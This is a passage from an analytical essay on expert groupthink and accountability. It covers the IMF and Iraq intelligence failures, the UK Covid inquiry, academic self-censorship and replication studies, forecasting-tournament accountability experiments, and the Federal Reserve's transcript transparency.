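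In a reply printed with the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's report, IMF staff called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that they had considered contrary views but wrongly judged the evidence against those views to be stronger. Most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too. The few people the evaluators praised for foreseeing it were mainly economists with doctorates from American or British universities, so hiring more varied staff might not have helped. The evaluators admitted that they had the benefit of hindsight, that their ranking of the causes was subjective, and that the whole profession lacked a good way to analyse how financial trouble spreads to the rest of the economy. The model that economists mainly used for policy discussions represented financial markets only crudely.

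The staff were also wary of advice that the IMF err more often on the side of warning. Officials might list every conceivable risk to protect themselves, and governments would start ignoring the warnings. The estimate on Iraq shows that an organisation trying not to miss another threat can report one that does not exist.

### Britain's Covid advisers

*Government failed public by preparing for wrong pandemic* (Thomas, 2024) summarises the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, on how well the country had prepared. The inquiry took evidence from former ministers, officials and scientists. It found that officials had planned for a flu pandemic and had no test-and-trace system that they could expand for a different disease. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and didn't question it enough. Advisory groups lacked the freedom to express dissenting views,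 and "groupthink" often undermined their advice. The inquiry recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge official thinking. Its verdict is harder to check than the other two because no one can look up an objection that an adviser never raised, as they can the response to Rajan's speech.

The second report, published in November 2025, covered decisions made during the pandemic and was much less critical of the scientists. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late", but credits SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, with high-quality advice given at extreme pace. One problem was that the government hadn't clearly told SAGE what it was trying to achieve. Scientists had joined SAGE by invitation, and the inquiry recommended recruiting experts openly, which might bring in people the existing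 advisers didn't know. But conformity among advisers can't explain why the government imposed only weak restrictions in England in autumn 2020 despite warnings.

Some scientists had objected to groupthink as an explanation before either report appeared. In 2021 Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former chief adviser, said "groupthink" 15 times in evidence to Parliament. Aldag notes that the psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury responded in *The Guardian* that blaming groupthink obscured the real reasons for bad decisions. Reicher and Drury had both advised the government during the pandemic, so they knew the process well but also had their own work to defend.

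Other critics attacked the inquiry's best-known figure. Its summary said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson criticised this figure in a post reported in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Ed Humpherson, who heads the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the inquiry in February 2026. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) objected that "established" overstated the certainty of a model. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the scientist who gave the evidence, that the model moved the earlier voluntary measures forward by a week, not just the lockdown. Moving the lockdown alone would presumably have saved fewer lives.

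The inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), replied the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, accepting that "established" was too definite and promising stronger checks on statistics. He added that the academic paper behind the figure had not made the assumption clear, and that the finding about timing stood because it depended on all the evidence, not on one model. Humpherson had not questioned that finding. Still, the inquiry's mistake closely resembled one in the Iraq estimate, where caveats were also lost from the main message. Connah quotes the inquiry's chair as accepting the "consensus of the evidence" that lockdown should have come a week earlier, but the witnesses who gave that evidence all knew by then how the first wave had gone.

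### Pressure or shared evidence

Governments set up inquiries after failures, which makes it hard to learn from the inquiries what causes failure. Suppose 80 of 100 official committees are close-knit, and a tenth of committees make a disastrous decision whether they are close-knit or not. Eight of the ten disasters will then come from close-knit committees. Anyone who studied only the disasters could easily conclude that cohesion caused them, although it made no difference.

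The Iraq estimate allows a small test of whether groupthink explains its errors. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged the section on ballistic missiles to be reasonable and faithful to the evidence. The same agencies wrote it in the same three weeks, and under the same managers, as the sections on chemical and nuclear weapons. If their culture made them misread the evidence on those weapons, it doesn't seem to have done so for missiles, where the evidence was better.

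People can also agree without pressure because they rely on the same evidence. If ten analysts each have an 80% chance of being right and rely on separate evidence, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. If they all rely on one informant who has the same 80% chance of being right, that chance is 1 in 5. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named CURVE BALL, and the American agencies never had direct access to him.

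The beliefs of people outside a group can help show whether its internal politics caused its mistake. PBS (2004) quoted Pat Roberts, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, as calling Iraq "a global intelligence failure". Foreign agencies were not subject to Washington's office politics, so if they made the same mistake, those politics can't be the whole explanation. Most private financial experts also failed to foresee the 2008 crash, though they had no IMF careers to protect. But these outsiders were not fully independent, since intelligence services share information and economists everywhere learn similar models.

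Shared evidence and shared models therefore seem to explain much of why so many people misjudged Iraq and the banks. They explain less well why the Energy Department's doubts about the tubes were missing from what the president received, or why nobody at the IMF followed up Rajan's speech. Those failures had more to do with who controlled the reports and what staff gained or lost by objecting.

Nobody knows how many other people had doubts and kept quiet. An anonymous poll of IMF staff in 2006 on the probability of a banking crisis in the United States would have helped show whether they were hiding doubts or had none. The 2009 survey came too late for that, because by then everyone knew the crisis had happened.

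## Conformity in academic fields

Hidden doubts are easier to detect in academic fields than in official committees, because researchers can poll professors anonymously and repeat published studies to see whether they hold up. Showing that a field is harmfully conformist requires evidence that it holds or professes a view the data don't support, and that rewards and penalties are the reason. Most of the research addresses only one of these two points.

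### After a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. Studies of whether older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories have found little support for this claim. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Zivin, 2019) examines the narrower question of what happens to a research topic when one of its most eminent scientists dies early.

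Azoulay and his co-authors found 452 leading life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these stars had led in the last five years of life, they used software to find other papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords, and treated each set as a small subfield. They then compared 3,076 of these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose star was still alive. For example, they matched a 1998 *Science* paper by Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who had died, with papers including one on hepatitis C from the same journal and year, led by a scientist who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the deaths.

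After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the star's subfield than otherwise expected. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years their extra papers had made up for the loss. Most of these scientists came from other subfields and used newer ideas from elsewhere to work on the subfield's main questions. Few were the star's old rivals. The increase was largest among papers that later became highly cited.

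| Later citations to the paper, compared with others of the same year | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Citations show that other scientists found these papers useful, though not that the papers were right. Still, the newcomers evidently had something to offer, so their delay needs explaining. The stars don't seem to have kept them out deliberately, since only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal health research grants in the five years before their deaths, and another three edited journals. The increase was about 13% after the death of a very highly cited star and 4% after the death of a less cited one. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star. They also found signs that a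 star's surviving collaborators could keep newcomers away, though many of those differences were too uncertain to rely on.

This doesn't quite show that the subfields had been wrong, because the newcomers mostly added to accepted ideas rather than overturning them. They also published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. An outsider who avoids a topic because a brilliant rival will probably make the discoveries first may be making the same sensible choice as Kitcher's chemists, who avoided crowded methods. However, the increase was largest in subfields that had been losing momentum before the star died, where we would expect newcomers to have had a good chance already.

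### What psychologists keep to themselves

An anonymous survey might reveal whether academics are afraid to contradict their colleagues. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, including Tetlock, interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions were taboo in their field. The researchers then chose ten of these conclusions, such as the claims that transgender identity is sometimes the product of social influence and that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. In late 2021 they asked psychology professors at 133 leading American universities to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that each claim was true and how reluctant they would be to share their view in a setting such as a conference.

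For each of the ten claims, at least one professor was certain it was true and another was certain it was false. On nine of them, professors who thought the claim was true were more reluctant to speak than those who doubted it. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where the doubters were more reluctant.

Self-censorship could make a field look more united than it is. Suppose 100 professors are evenly divided over a claim, and 30 of the 50 who believe it stay silent, along with 10 of the 50 who don't. Their colleagues will hear 20 people for the claim and 40 against, and may conclude that two-thirds of the field rejects it. Counting the people who speak up at a conference is therefore a poor way to find out what psychologists think, though this doesn't show that the claim is true.

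The answers also give some evidence about what professors sincerely believe. If wanting approval had strongly shaped their beliefs, we would expect anonymous answers to cluster around the approved view. But on six of the ten claims, the average answer was within ten points of the midpoint. On two others, including the claim that men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution, it leaned towards the taboo side. At least on these topics, preference falsification or silence seems more common than reputation-driven belief.

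Only 470 of the 4,603 professors invited (about 10%) answered any of the questions. Those who did were similar to the whole group in age, sex, academic rank and politics, judging by a random sample of 300. But nobody can check whether they were as frightened as the professors who didn't answer. People angry about censorship may have been more likely to take part, and the most fearful less likely.

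Fear of how others will react can keep someone quiet even if it is mistaken. On average, the professors rated their fear of being attacked on social media for sharing their views at 64 out of 100, their fear of ostracism at 55, and their fear of being fired at 18. Yet the same professors had little desire to discourage research on any of the ten claims, and most of them despised colleagues who petitioned journals to retract papers on moral grounds. Perhaps they overestimated their colleagues' hostility, or perhaps a small minority can do a lot of damage. The fear has some basis. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which between 4% and 11% of American faculty said their institutions had disciplined them, or threatened to, over their teaching or research.

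Tenured professors self-censored about as much as untenured ones, averaging 40.0 and 40.6 respectively on the 100-point scale. If professors stayed silent mainly to protect their jobs, those with tenure should speak more freely. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure doesn't help because it can't protect professors from what they fear most, such as ostracism. This fits the argument that experts respond to what their allies think of them, and suggests that job security alone won't make them candid.

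### Politics and estimates

Researchers' views might also affect the results they get. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied this using an earlier experiment in which 71 teams were given the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the 158 researchers said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then produced 1,253 estimates of the effect, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

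Teams that favoured immigration found a statistically significant fall in support for social programmes in 2.8% of their estimates, compared with 11.9% for teams that opposed immigration. The two groups' average estimates were close until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines and experience, which made the gap large. Five choices about how to analyse the data accounted for about two-thirds of that gap. Other participants scored the methods without knowing which team had used them, and gave lower marks to teams at both political extremes than to moderate teams.

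The original analysis of the experiment found no effect of researchers' characteristics on their results. Borjas and Breznau, one of whom had helped run the experiment, say this was because it held the teams' methods constant. If politics affects results by affecting the choice of method, holding the method constant hides the effect. This is like testing whether rich parents help their children get into university by comparing only children who went to the same schools.

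Auspurg and Brüderl then reanalysed the data in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They reproduced the published numbers, but found that a coding error had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the theory. They concluded that the link with ideology wasn't robust. According to Heterodox Academy, about 12% of the teams opposed immigration. That is eight or nine teams, so a few could easily change the result. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, called the finding "a goner", but allowed that such research might still be biased.

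In a City Journal account of the study, Borjas and Breznau warned that a scientific consensus can be biased, since half the researchers wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. Those figures don't depend on the disputed analysis, but the imbalance biases a consensus only if researchers' opinions affect their results, which is now in doubt. Even if the original finding had held up, it would have shown that researchers favour their own politics, which is different from adopting the politics their colleagues reward.

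Older evidence suggests that reviewers favor conclusions they like. In an experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, described by Borjas and Breznau, psychologists reviewed a paper about students who had occupied a campus building. The paper had two versions, identical except that the activists had better psychological well-being than other students in one and worse in the other. Left-leaning psychologists rated the version with the healthier activists significantly higher. An author who expects such reviewers has a reason to favor the conclusion they prefer, whatever the author's own politics.

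### Half the papers replicated

Repeating a field's studies is a more direct way to find out whether its researchers believe too much. An American defence research agency funded the largest attempt so far, a programme called Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which reported in April 2026. Its 865 researchers drew on 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education.

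*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of 164 of these papers. The findings of 49% replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. About 40% of the new results showed no clear effect, and about 10% were significant in the opposite direction. The median effect size also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means one perfectly predicts the other.

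Small sample sizes can explain few of the failures, since most replications were large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size. But the 49% depends on what counts as success, and the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 measures. A single failed replication also doesn't prove the original finding wrong.

Some of the decline would happen even if every researcher were honest. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and a study has 100 participants. By the usual standard, the result is statistically significant only if the study finds an effect of at least about 0.20, twice the true size. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be too large. SCORE's researchers checked 200 papers and found that about 90% of the reported results were significant, which suggests that something like this selection occurs.

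Other parts of SCORE reanalysed the original data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five independent analysts re-examined each of 100 papers using whatever methods they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, no clear conclusion 24% and the opposite conclusion 2%. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers assessed, so checking was often impossible.

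These replication failures aren't direct evidence that academic fields are conformist. Many of the claims were new and surprising, and a field that publishes too many surprising claims has a different problem from one that suppresses dissent. Political conformity doesn't obviously explain the failures either. Economists are politically more mixed than sociologists, yet 42.5% of the economics papers replicated, compared with 51% of the sociology papers. With 24 papers in one field and 18 in the other, that difference could easily be chance, but there's no sign that the more politically mixed field did better. Tyner and colleagues think the real problem is overconfidence. They point out that nobody knows the ideal replication rate, since risky research will produce many false leads.

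### Could other researchers tell?

SCORE also asked people to predict which findings would replicate. One group, Replication Markets, had participants answer surveys and trade assets that paid out according to the results, and used the prices as forecasts. The other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated much of the programme, reported their success rates as 76% and 78%.

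Those figures are for the best-performing measure of each method. The preprint behind them, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026), gives a median of 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). It tested the forecasts against only 37 replications, so the margin of error on the 73% is about 14 percentage points either way. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time over 132 replications, but presented this as a reason for experts not to trust their instincts.

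Earlier results were similar. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (*Predicting replicability*, 2021) pooled four projects and found that prediction markets were right about 73% of 103 findings. But forecasters don't always do so well. For claims about Covid-19, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) puts the average accuracy of experienced forecasters at 0.57, not significantly different from that of beginners. Cancer researchers asked to predict replications in their own field did worse than chance, according to The Scientist's *Preclinical Cancer Studies Not as Reproducible as Thought*.

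Social scientists are moderately good at spotting weak findings. Some people conclude from this that if journals publish findings that researchers can tell are weak, publication must reward something other than belief that the findings are true.

This argument has several problems. The forecasts combined many people's opinions, while a journal typically asks two or three reviewers. The forecasters also worked from 2019 onwards, so unlike a reviewer in 2010, they had learned from a decade of failed replications to distrust small studies with surprising results. And researchers often believe the weak findings. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares market forecasts with actual results and finds that the markets were too optimistic, which suggests sincere overconfidence more than cynicism.

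But reviewers in 2010 had some of the relevant evidence. Gordon and colleagues found that the strength of the original statistical result, which any reviewer could have checked, helped predict whether a finding would replicate. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* likewise offers a simple statistical measure as a cheap alternative to markets.

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, half of which would replicate, and it can predict whether a paper will replicate with 73% accuracy, both for papers that would and for papers that wouldn't. If it rejected every paper it predicted would fail, about 73% of the papers it accepted would replicate, up from 50%. It would also reject 13 or 14 sound papers, but leading journals already reject most submissions, including many sound ones. If journals cared mainly about whether findings hold up, they would probably have tried something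 like this.

Journals evidently reward novelty as well as credibility. Melanie Mitchell, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, recently tried to replicate a paper and got different results. The New York Times reports that a journal rejected her work for lacking novelty. A journal can reasonably publish an exciting claim that has a 40% chance of being right, provided that readers understand the odds and somebody checks it later. But readers tend to treat publication as a sign that a claim is true, and researchers get little credit for checking. Criticism of journals therefore seems partly right. However, rewarding novelty encourages researchers to surprise their colleagues, which works against the pressure to agree with them.

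### The case for some conformity

When one researcher disagrees with everyone else in a field, the field is usually right. Suppose ten researchers study a question separately, each with a 70% chance of getting the right answer, and they split nine to one. The odds are almost 900 to 1 that the nine are right. But if all nine relied on the same data set, the odds are even, and outsiders often can't tell whether they did.

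Trusting the wrong dissenter can be disastrous. The biologist Peter Duesberg was a distinguished cancer researcher when he began to argue in the 1980s that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. Almost everyone in the field disagreed, but President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa took such arguments seriously, and his government delayed providing HIV drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

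Fields also need shared methods. If every laboratory measured depression differently, nobody could combine the results or tell whether one study contradicted another. Azoulay and colleagues, whose results seem to reflect badly on powerful insiders, accept that gatekeeping may help a young field build on common assumptions. They add that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks early on. For these reasons, they draw no policy conclusions from their study.

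But scientists who want only to find the truth can still agree too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to show how. The simulated scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that might be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and shares the results with certain colleagues. If the new method is better but does badly at first, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would have shown it was better.

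In a simplified example, an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows yet that the new one is better. Three laboratories each try the new treatment on ten patients and will drop it if fewer than half recover. If they pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that fewer than half of the 30 patients recover and all three laboratories drop the better treatment. If each looks only at its own ten patients, it has a 17% chance of dropping the treatment, but the chance that all three drop it is only about 0.5%. Any laboratory that keeps trying the treatment can eventually persuade the others.

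If the three laboratories work in isolation, however, there is a 42% chance that at least one will drop the better treatment, and its patients will be worse off until it hears from the others. Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations. Scientists who each communicated with only two neighbours settled on the better method more often than scientists who all communicated with one another, but they took longer.

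*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) attributes a mistake in research on stomach ulcers to a prominent, misleading result that reached everyone in the field at once. This explanation does not require researchers to have been afraid of contradicting their colleagues. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but most researchers gave up the idea after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, apparently because it used an unsuitable stain. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

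Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested Zollman's result in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, their studies are small and the two methods are nearly equal. On easier questions it just slows everyone down. Much of social science seems closer to the hard case, given how small its effects turned out to be in SCORE.

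Stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication. In Zollman's 2010 simulations, scientists who began with strong opinions kept testing their favourite method after early failures, so the community didn't abandon it too soon. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they could go on disagreeing long after there was enough evidence to settle the question.

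## Experiments on holding people to account for accuracy

Psychologists have varied the rewards for judgement in laboratory experiments. Inquiries and surveys don't, so they can't show how experts would have judged under different rewards. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards that view. They become more self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed person who cares about accuracy and whose own view they don't know. Those conditions rarely occur together by chance. One of the researchers told The Atlantic that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" had helped, and that most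 forms had not.

### Known and unknown audiences

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some gave their views anonymously. Others expected to defend theirs in a recorded conversation with another participant. The experimenters described this partner as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.8. People expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.5, and those expecting a conservative partner averaged 4.4.

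These participants may have partly changed their minds. Before stating their attitudes, they had written down their thoughts, which the experimenters promised to keep anonymous. Even in those notes, people expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.93 among those expecting a conservative. Participants who had to state their attitudes before listing their thoughts hardly shifted. Tetlock and his colleagues concluded that people had changed their answers largely by imagining the other person's arguments. This looks like a small, quick version of reputation-driven belief, though nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted beyond the session.

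People who answered to a partner they knew nothing about wrote down more complex thoughts than people who answered to nobody. Their average scores were 2.05 and 1.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 means a single line of argument and 3 means recognising at least two considerations without connecting them. But when participants had already stated their attitudes, answering to an unknown partner lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39, because they used their thinking to defend themselves. Experts who have already published their opinions are in much the same situation.

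Opinions about the death penalty have no correct answer, so this experiment couldn't test accuracy. In 1987 Tetlock and Jae Il Kim asked people to predict how strangers would answer a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions were less overconfident. Tetlock and colleagues note that making a judgement seem more important increased overconfidence. Raising the stakes is therefore a different treatment from asking for reasons, although both could be called "more accountability".

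Thinking harder doesn't always help either. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which people held accountable paid more attention to nearly useless information, or put more resources into a failing project. Someone who has to defend an estimate may feel obliged to use every available fact. Hall (2015), reviewing later work, adds two other harms, flawed performance appraisals and increased age stereotyping.

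People with jobs to protect may also respond differently from students. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) put advertising staff through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

### When rewarding accuracy adds noise

In 1996 the psychologists Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process and outcome accountability. Participants estimated how likely other people were to hold particular attitudes. Process accountability improved their calibration, while outcome accountability made their estimates vary more without following the truth any more closely.

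The task itself could produce this result. Suppose 60% of students support a policy, and the available facts about each student don't help predict which ones do. The best answer is 60% every time, for an average Brier score of 0.48. A participant eager to be right might look for clues in those facts anyway, and answer 80% for some students and 40% for others. If these guesses are unrelated to the truth, the average score worsens to 0.56. Most experiments of this kind last a single session, so participants have little chance to learn that their clues are worthless. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which encourages the batter to try without explaining how to succeed.

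In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment*, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability worked better than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but lost this advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. For example, troops near a border are less alarming during an annual exercise than when the army is also building field hospitals. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) reported no benefit from process accountability.

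Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that the laboratory results apply to organisations. In most experiments, people under process accountability didn't know which methods their evaluators approved of. Organisations usually have approved procedures, and employees can satisfy their boss by following them, even if the procedures are bad. The experimenters also tended to promise the process group an interview about their reasoning, while the outcome group often got only a cash bonus. An interview may suggest to participants that someone values their thinking, and that alone could improve their performance. Patil and colleagues add that changing a word or two in the instructions can turn a polite request into a demand.

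### Ten months of forecasting

Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov, Patil, Mellers and Tetlock ran a longer experiment from August 2014 to June 2015, as part of a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence. The 1,850 participants first took a 90-minute online course that taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before. They could then answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before the new year, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

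The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of accountability. The outcome group received Brier scores and rankings as questions closed, about three times a month. The process group received monthly scores out of 100. Half of the score rewarded habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and reading linked news stories. For the other half, fellow trained forecasters rated how useful each written explanation was. The researchers told the process group that bad luck on a question would not hurt their scores. A hybrid group was judged equally on accuracy and method.

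| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | How often an explanation changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (outcome) | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both equally (hybrid) | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method (process) | 0.33 | 10.6% |

For comparison, someone who put 63% on the right answer to every yes-or-no question would score about 0.28, and someone who put 59% on it would score about 0.33. The difference between individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups was smaller, and on one of the two accuracy measures it could easily have been chance. The two groups of individuals were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. We would expect this if people were learning from their results, which participants in a single laboratory session can't do.

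In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. But the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worst. Perhaps good forecasters update often because they have noticed something new. If so, rewarding updates won't make other people notice more. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one version of each system and that more detailed advice might have helped the process group.

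A separately recruited group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.41, roughly what someone would score by always putting 55% on the right answer. The researchers warn that this group was not well matched with the others, since its members faced fewer entry requirements and had no training. The lack of training probably mattered little, because a group with outcome accountability but no training scored 0.27. But the group without accountability also received no feedback on how its forecasts had turned out, so its poor score could reflect the lack of accountability or the lack of feedback.

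The comparison between the outcome and process groups is cleaner because both learned what had happened on each question. But the process group didn't see its Brier scores until the season ended, so the outcome group had more precise feedback as well as a different incentive. The stakes were modest: participants received a score and a place in a ranking, and nobody risked losing a job. These stakes were associated with better forecasts, but the results can't show whether a heavy penalty would improve forecasts further or make people herd. Participants who worked alone couldn't have herded, because they never saw anyone else's forecasts.

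Process accountability did better at spreading knowledge, because the process group wrote the explanations most likely to persuade readers to change their own forecasts. Across all the groups, 85% of these changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group wrote the explanation. Persuasiveness matters in a ministry because an analyst's judgement is of little use until someone else acts on it. A person who answers only for accuracy has little reason to write a good explanation. The hybrid group was nearly as accurate as the outcome group and nearly as persuasive as the process group.

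### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provides evidence about people with real reputations at stake. Staff recorded its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members assumed the same would happen to new ones. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

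Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared what 19 members said in the four years before and after the discovery. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used software that groups words that tend to occur together into topics, such as inflation or trade, and measured how much attention each member gave to each topic. Another economist, Ellen Meade, had read many of the transcripts and recorded who disagreed with Greenspan's proposals. Hansen and his colleagues used her record to find which topics went with disagreement, and from those topics estimated how likely any speaker was to dissent.

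After the change, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have replaced conversation with prepared remarks. Hansen and colleagues note that Woolley and Gardner, in *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation*, also found fewer speakers per 100 words. But the economy was also changing, and the Federal Reserve had begun lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions.

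Hansen and his colleagues therefore compared newer members with long-serving ones. Career concerns should affect newcomers more, because they have more of a reputation to make, while changes in the economy or the editing should affect both groups about equally. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young president with "a family to feed" opposes the governors more moderately.

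| Change among newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience, as a percentage of the earlier average | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | −6% (could be chance) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (could be chance) | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics, on three measures | −1% to −7% | 0% to +6% (two could be chance) |

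Members prepare for the discussion of the economy over several weeks. Newcomers brought more figures and a wider range of topics to that discussion, which suggests that they had prepared more, an effect Hansen and his colleagues call discipline. In the policy discussion, Greenspan gave his opinion first, and members had to respond. Newcomers still used more figures, but they withdrew from the debate and kept to fewer topics. Their estimated chance of going along with Greenspan rose by 3.5%, which suggests conformity.

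Some of this evidence is shaky. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false date for the change, October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy still appeared to rise by a similar amount, though the rise was not statistically significant. When the researchers used Meade's own record of disagreement instead of the software's estimate, they found no clear sign that newcomers had become less willing to dissent than their colleagues.

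To judge the net effect, the researchers measured members' influence, counting a member as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talked about the same topics. Newcomers' influence rose after the change, both on the committee as a whole and on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. However, a newcomer who had only become better at guessing what Greenspan would raise next would also look influential. The researchers did not test whether the committee set interest rates any better after the change.

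Transcripts also omit what members say outside the meeting, where Calomiris (2020) argues they now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements. The committee consists of seven governors, who work in Washington alongside the chairman, and the presidents of 12 regional banks. By his figures, governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 and only four from 1994 to 2013. The presidents, who are less able to drop in on the chairman, went from about 4.6 dissents a year to 3.6. The timing fits the publication of transcripts but doesn't prove that publication caused the change. Hansen and his colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the presidents, so private meetings probably don't explain the changes they measured. But if governors did take their arguments elsewhere, openness had a drawback that the transcripts can't show.

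### What committees and ministries could copy

Most officials know the views of the audience they face. An adviser usually knows what the minister has promised, and the minister can read the polls. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that American presidential candidates have an incentive to compete for the median voter, another known audience. A committee chair could wait to give an opinion until everyone else has spoken, but Greenspan opened the policy discussion with his. Freeing experts from politicians wouldn't necessarily help. Tetlock and Mellers warn that intelligence analysts who answered only to each other might start writing like academics, "only for each other".

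Accountability also usually comes too late to make people more self-critical, because they need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. Governments often demand explanations after something has failed, when officials have already committed themselves and have a reason to defend what they did. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), writing about the rush to redesign American intelligence after the September 11 attacks, called accountability "more mantra than panacea".

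The forecasters also answered many clear questions and soon learned whether they were right. A central bank is in a fairly similar position, since it can compare its forecasts with published inflation and unemployment figures several times a year. Intelligence agencies could also check many of their judgements against outcomes. A committee preparing for the next pandemic can't do this for the pandemic itself, but it could be held to account for its reasoning and could score its forecasts of smaller events in the meantime.

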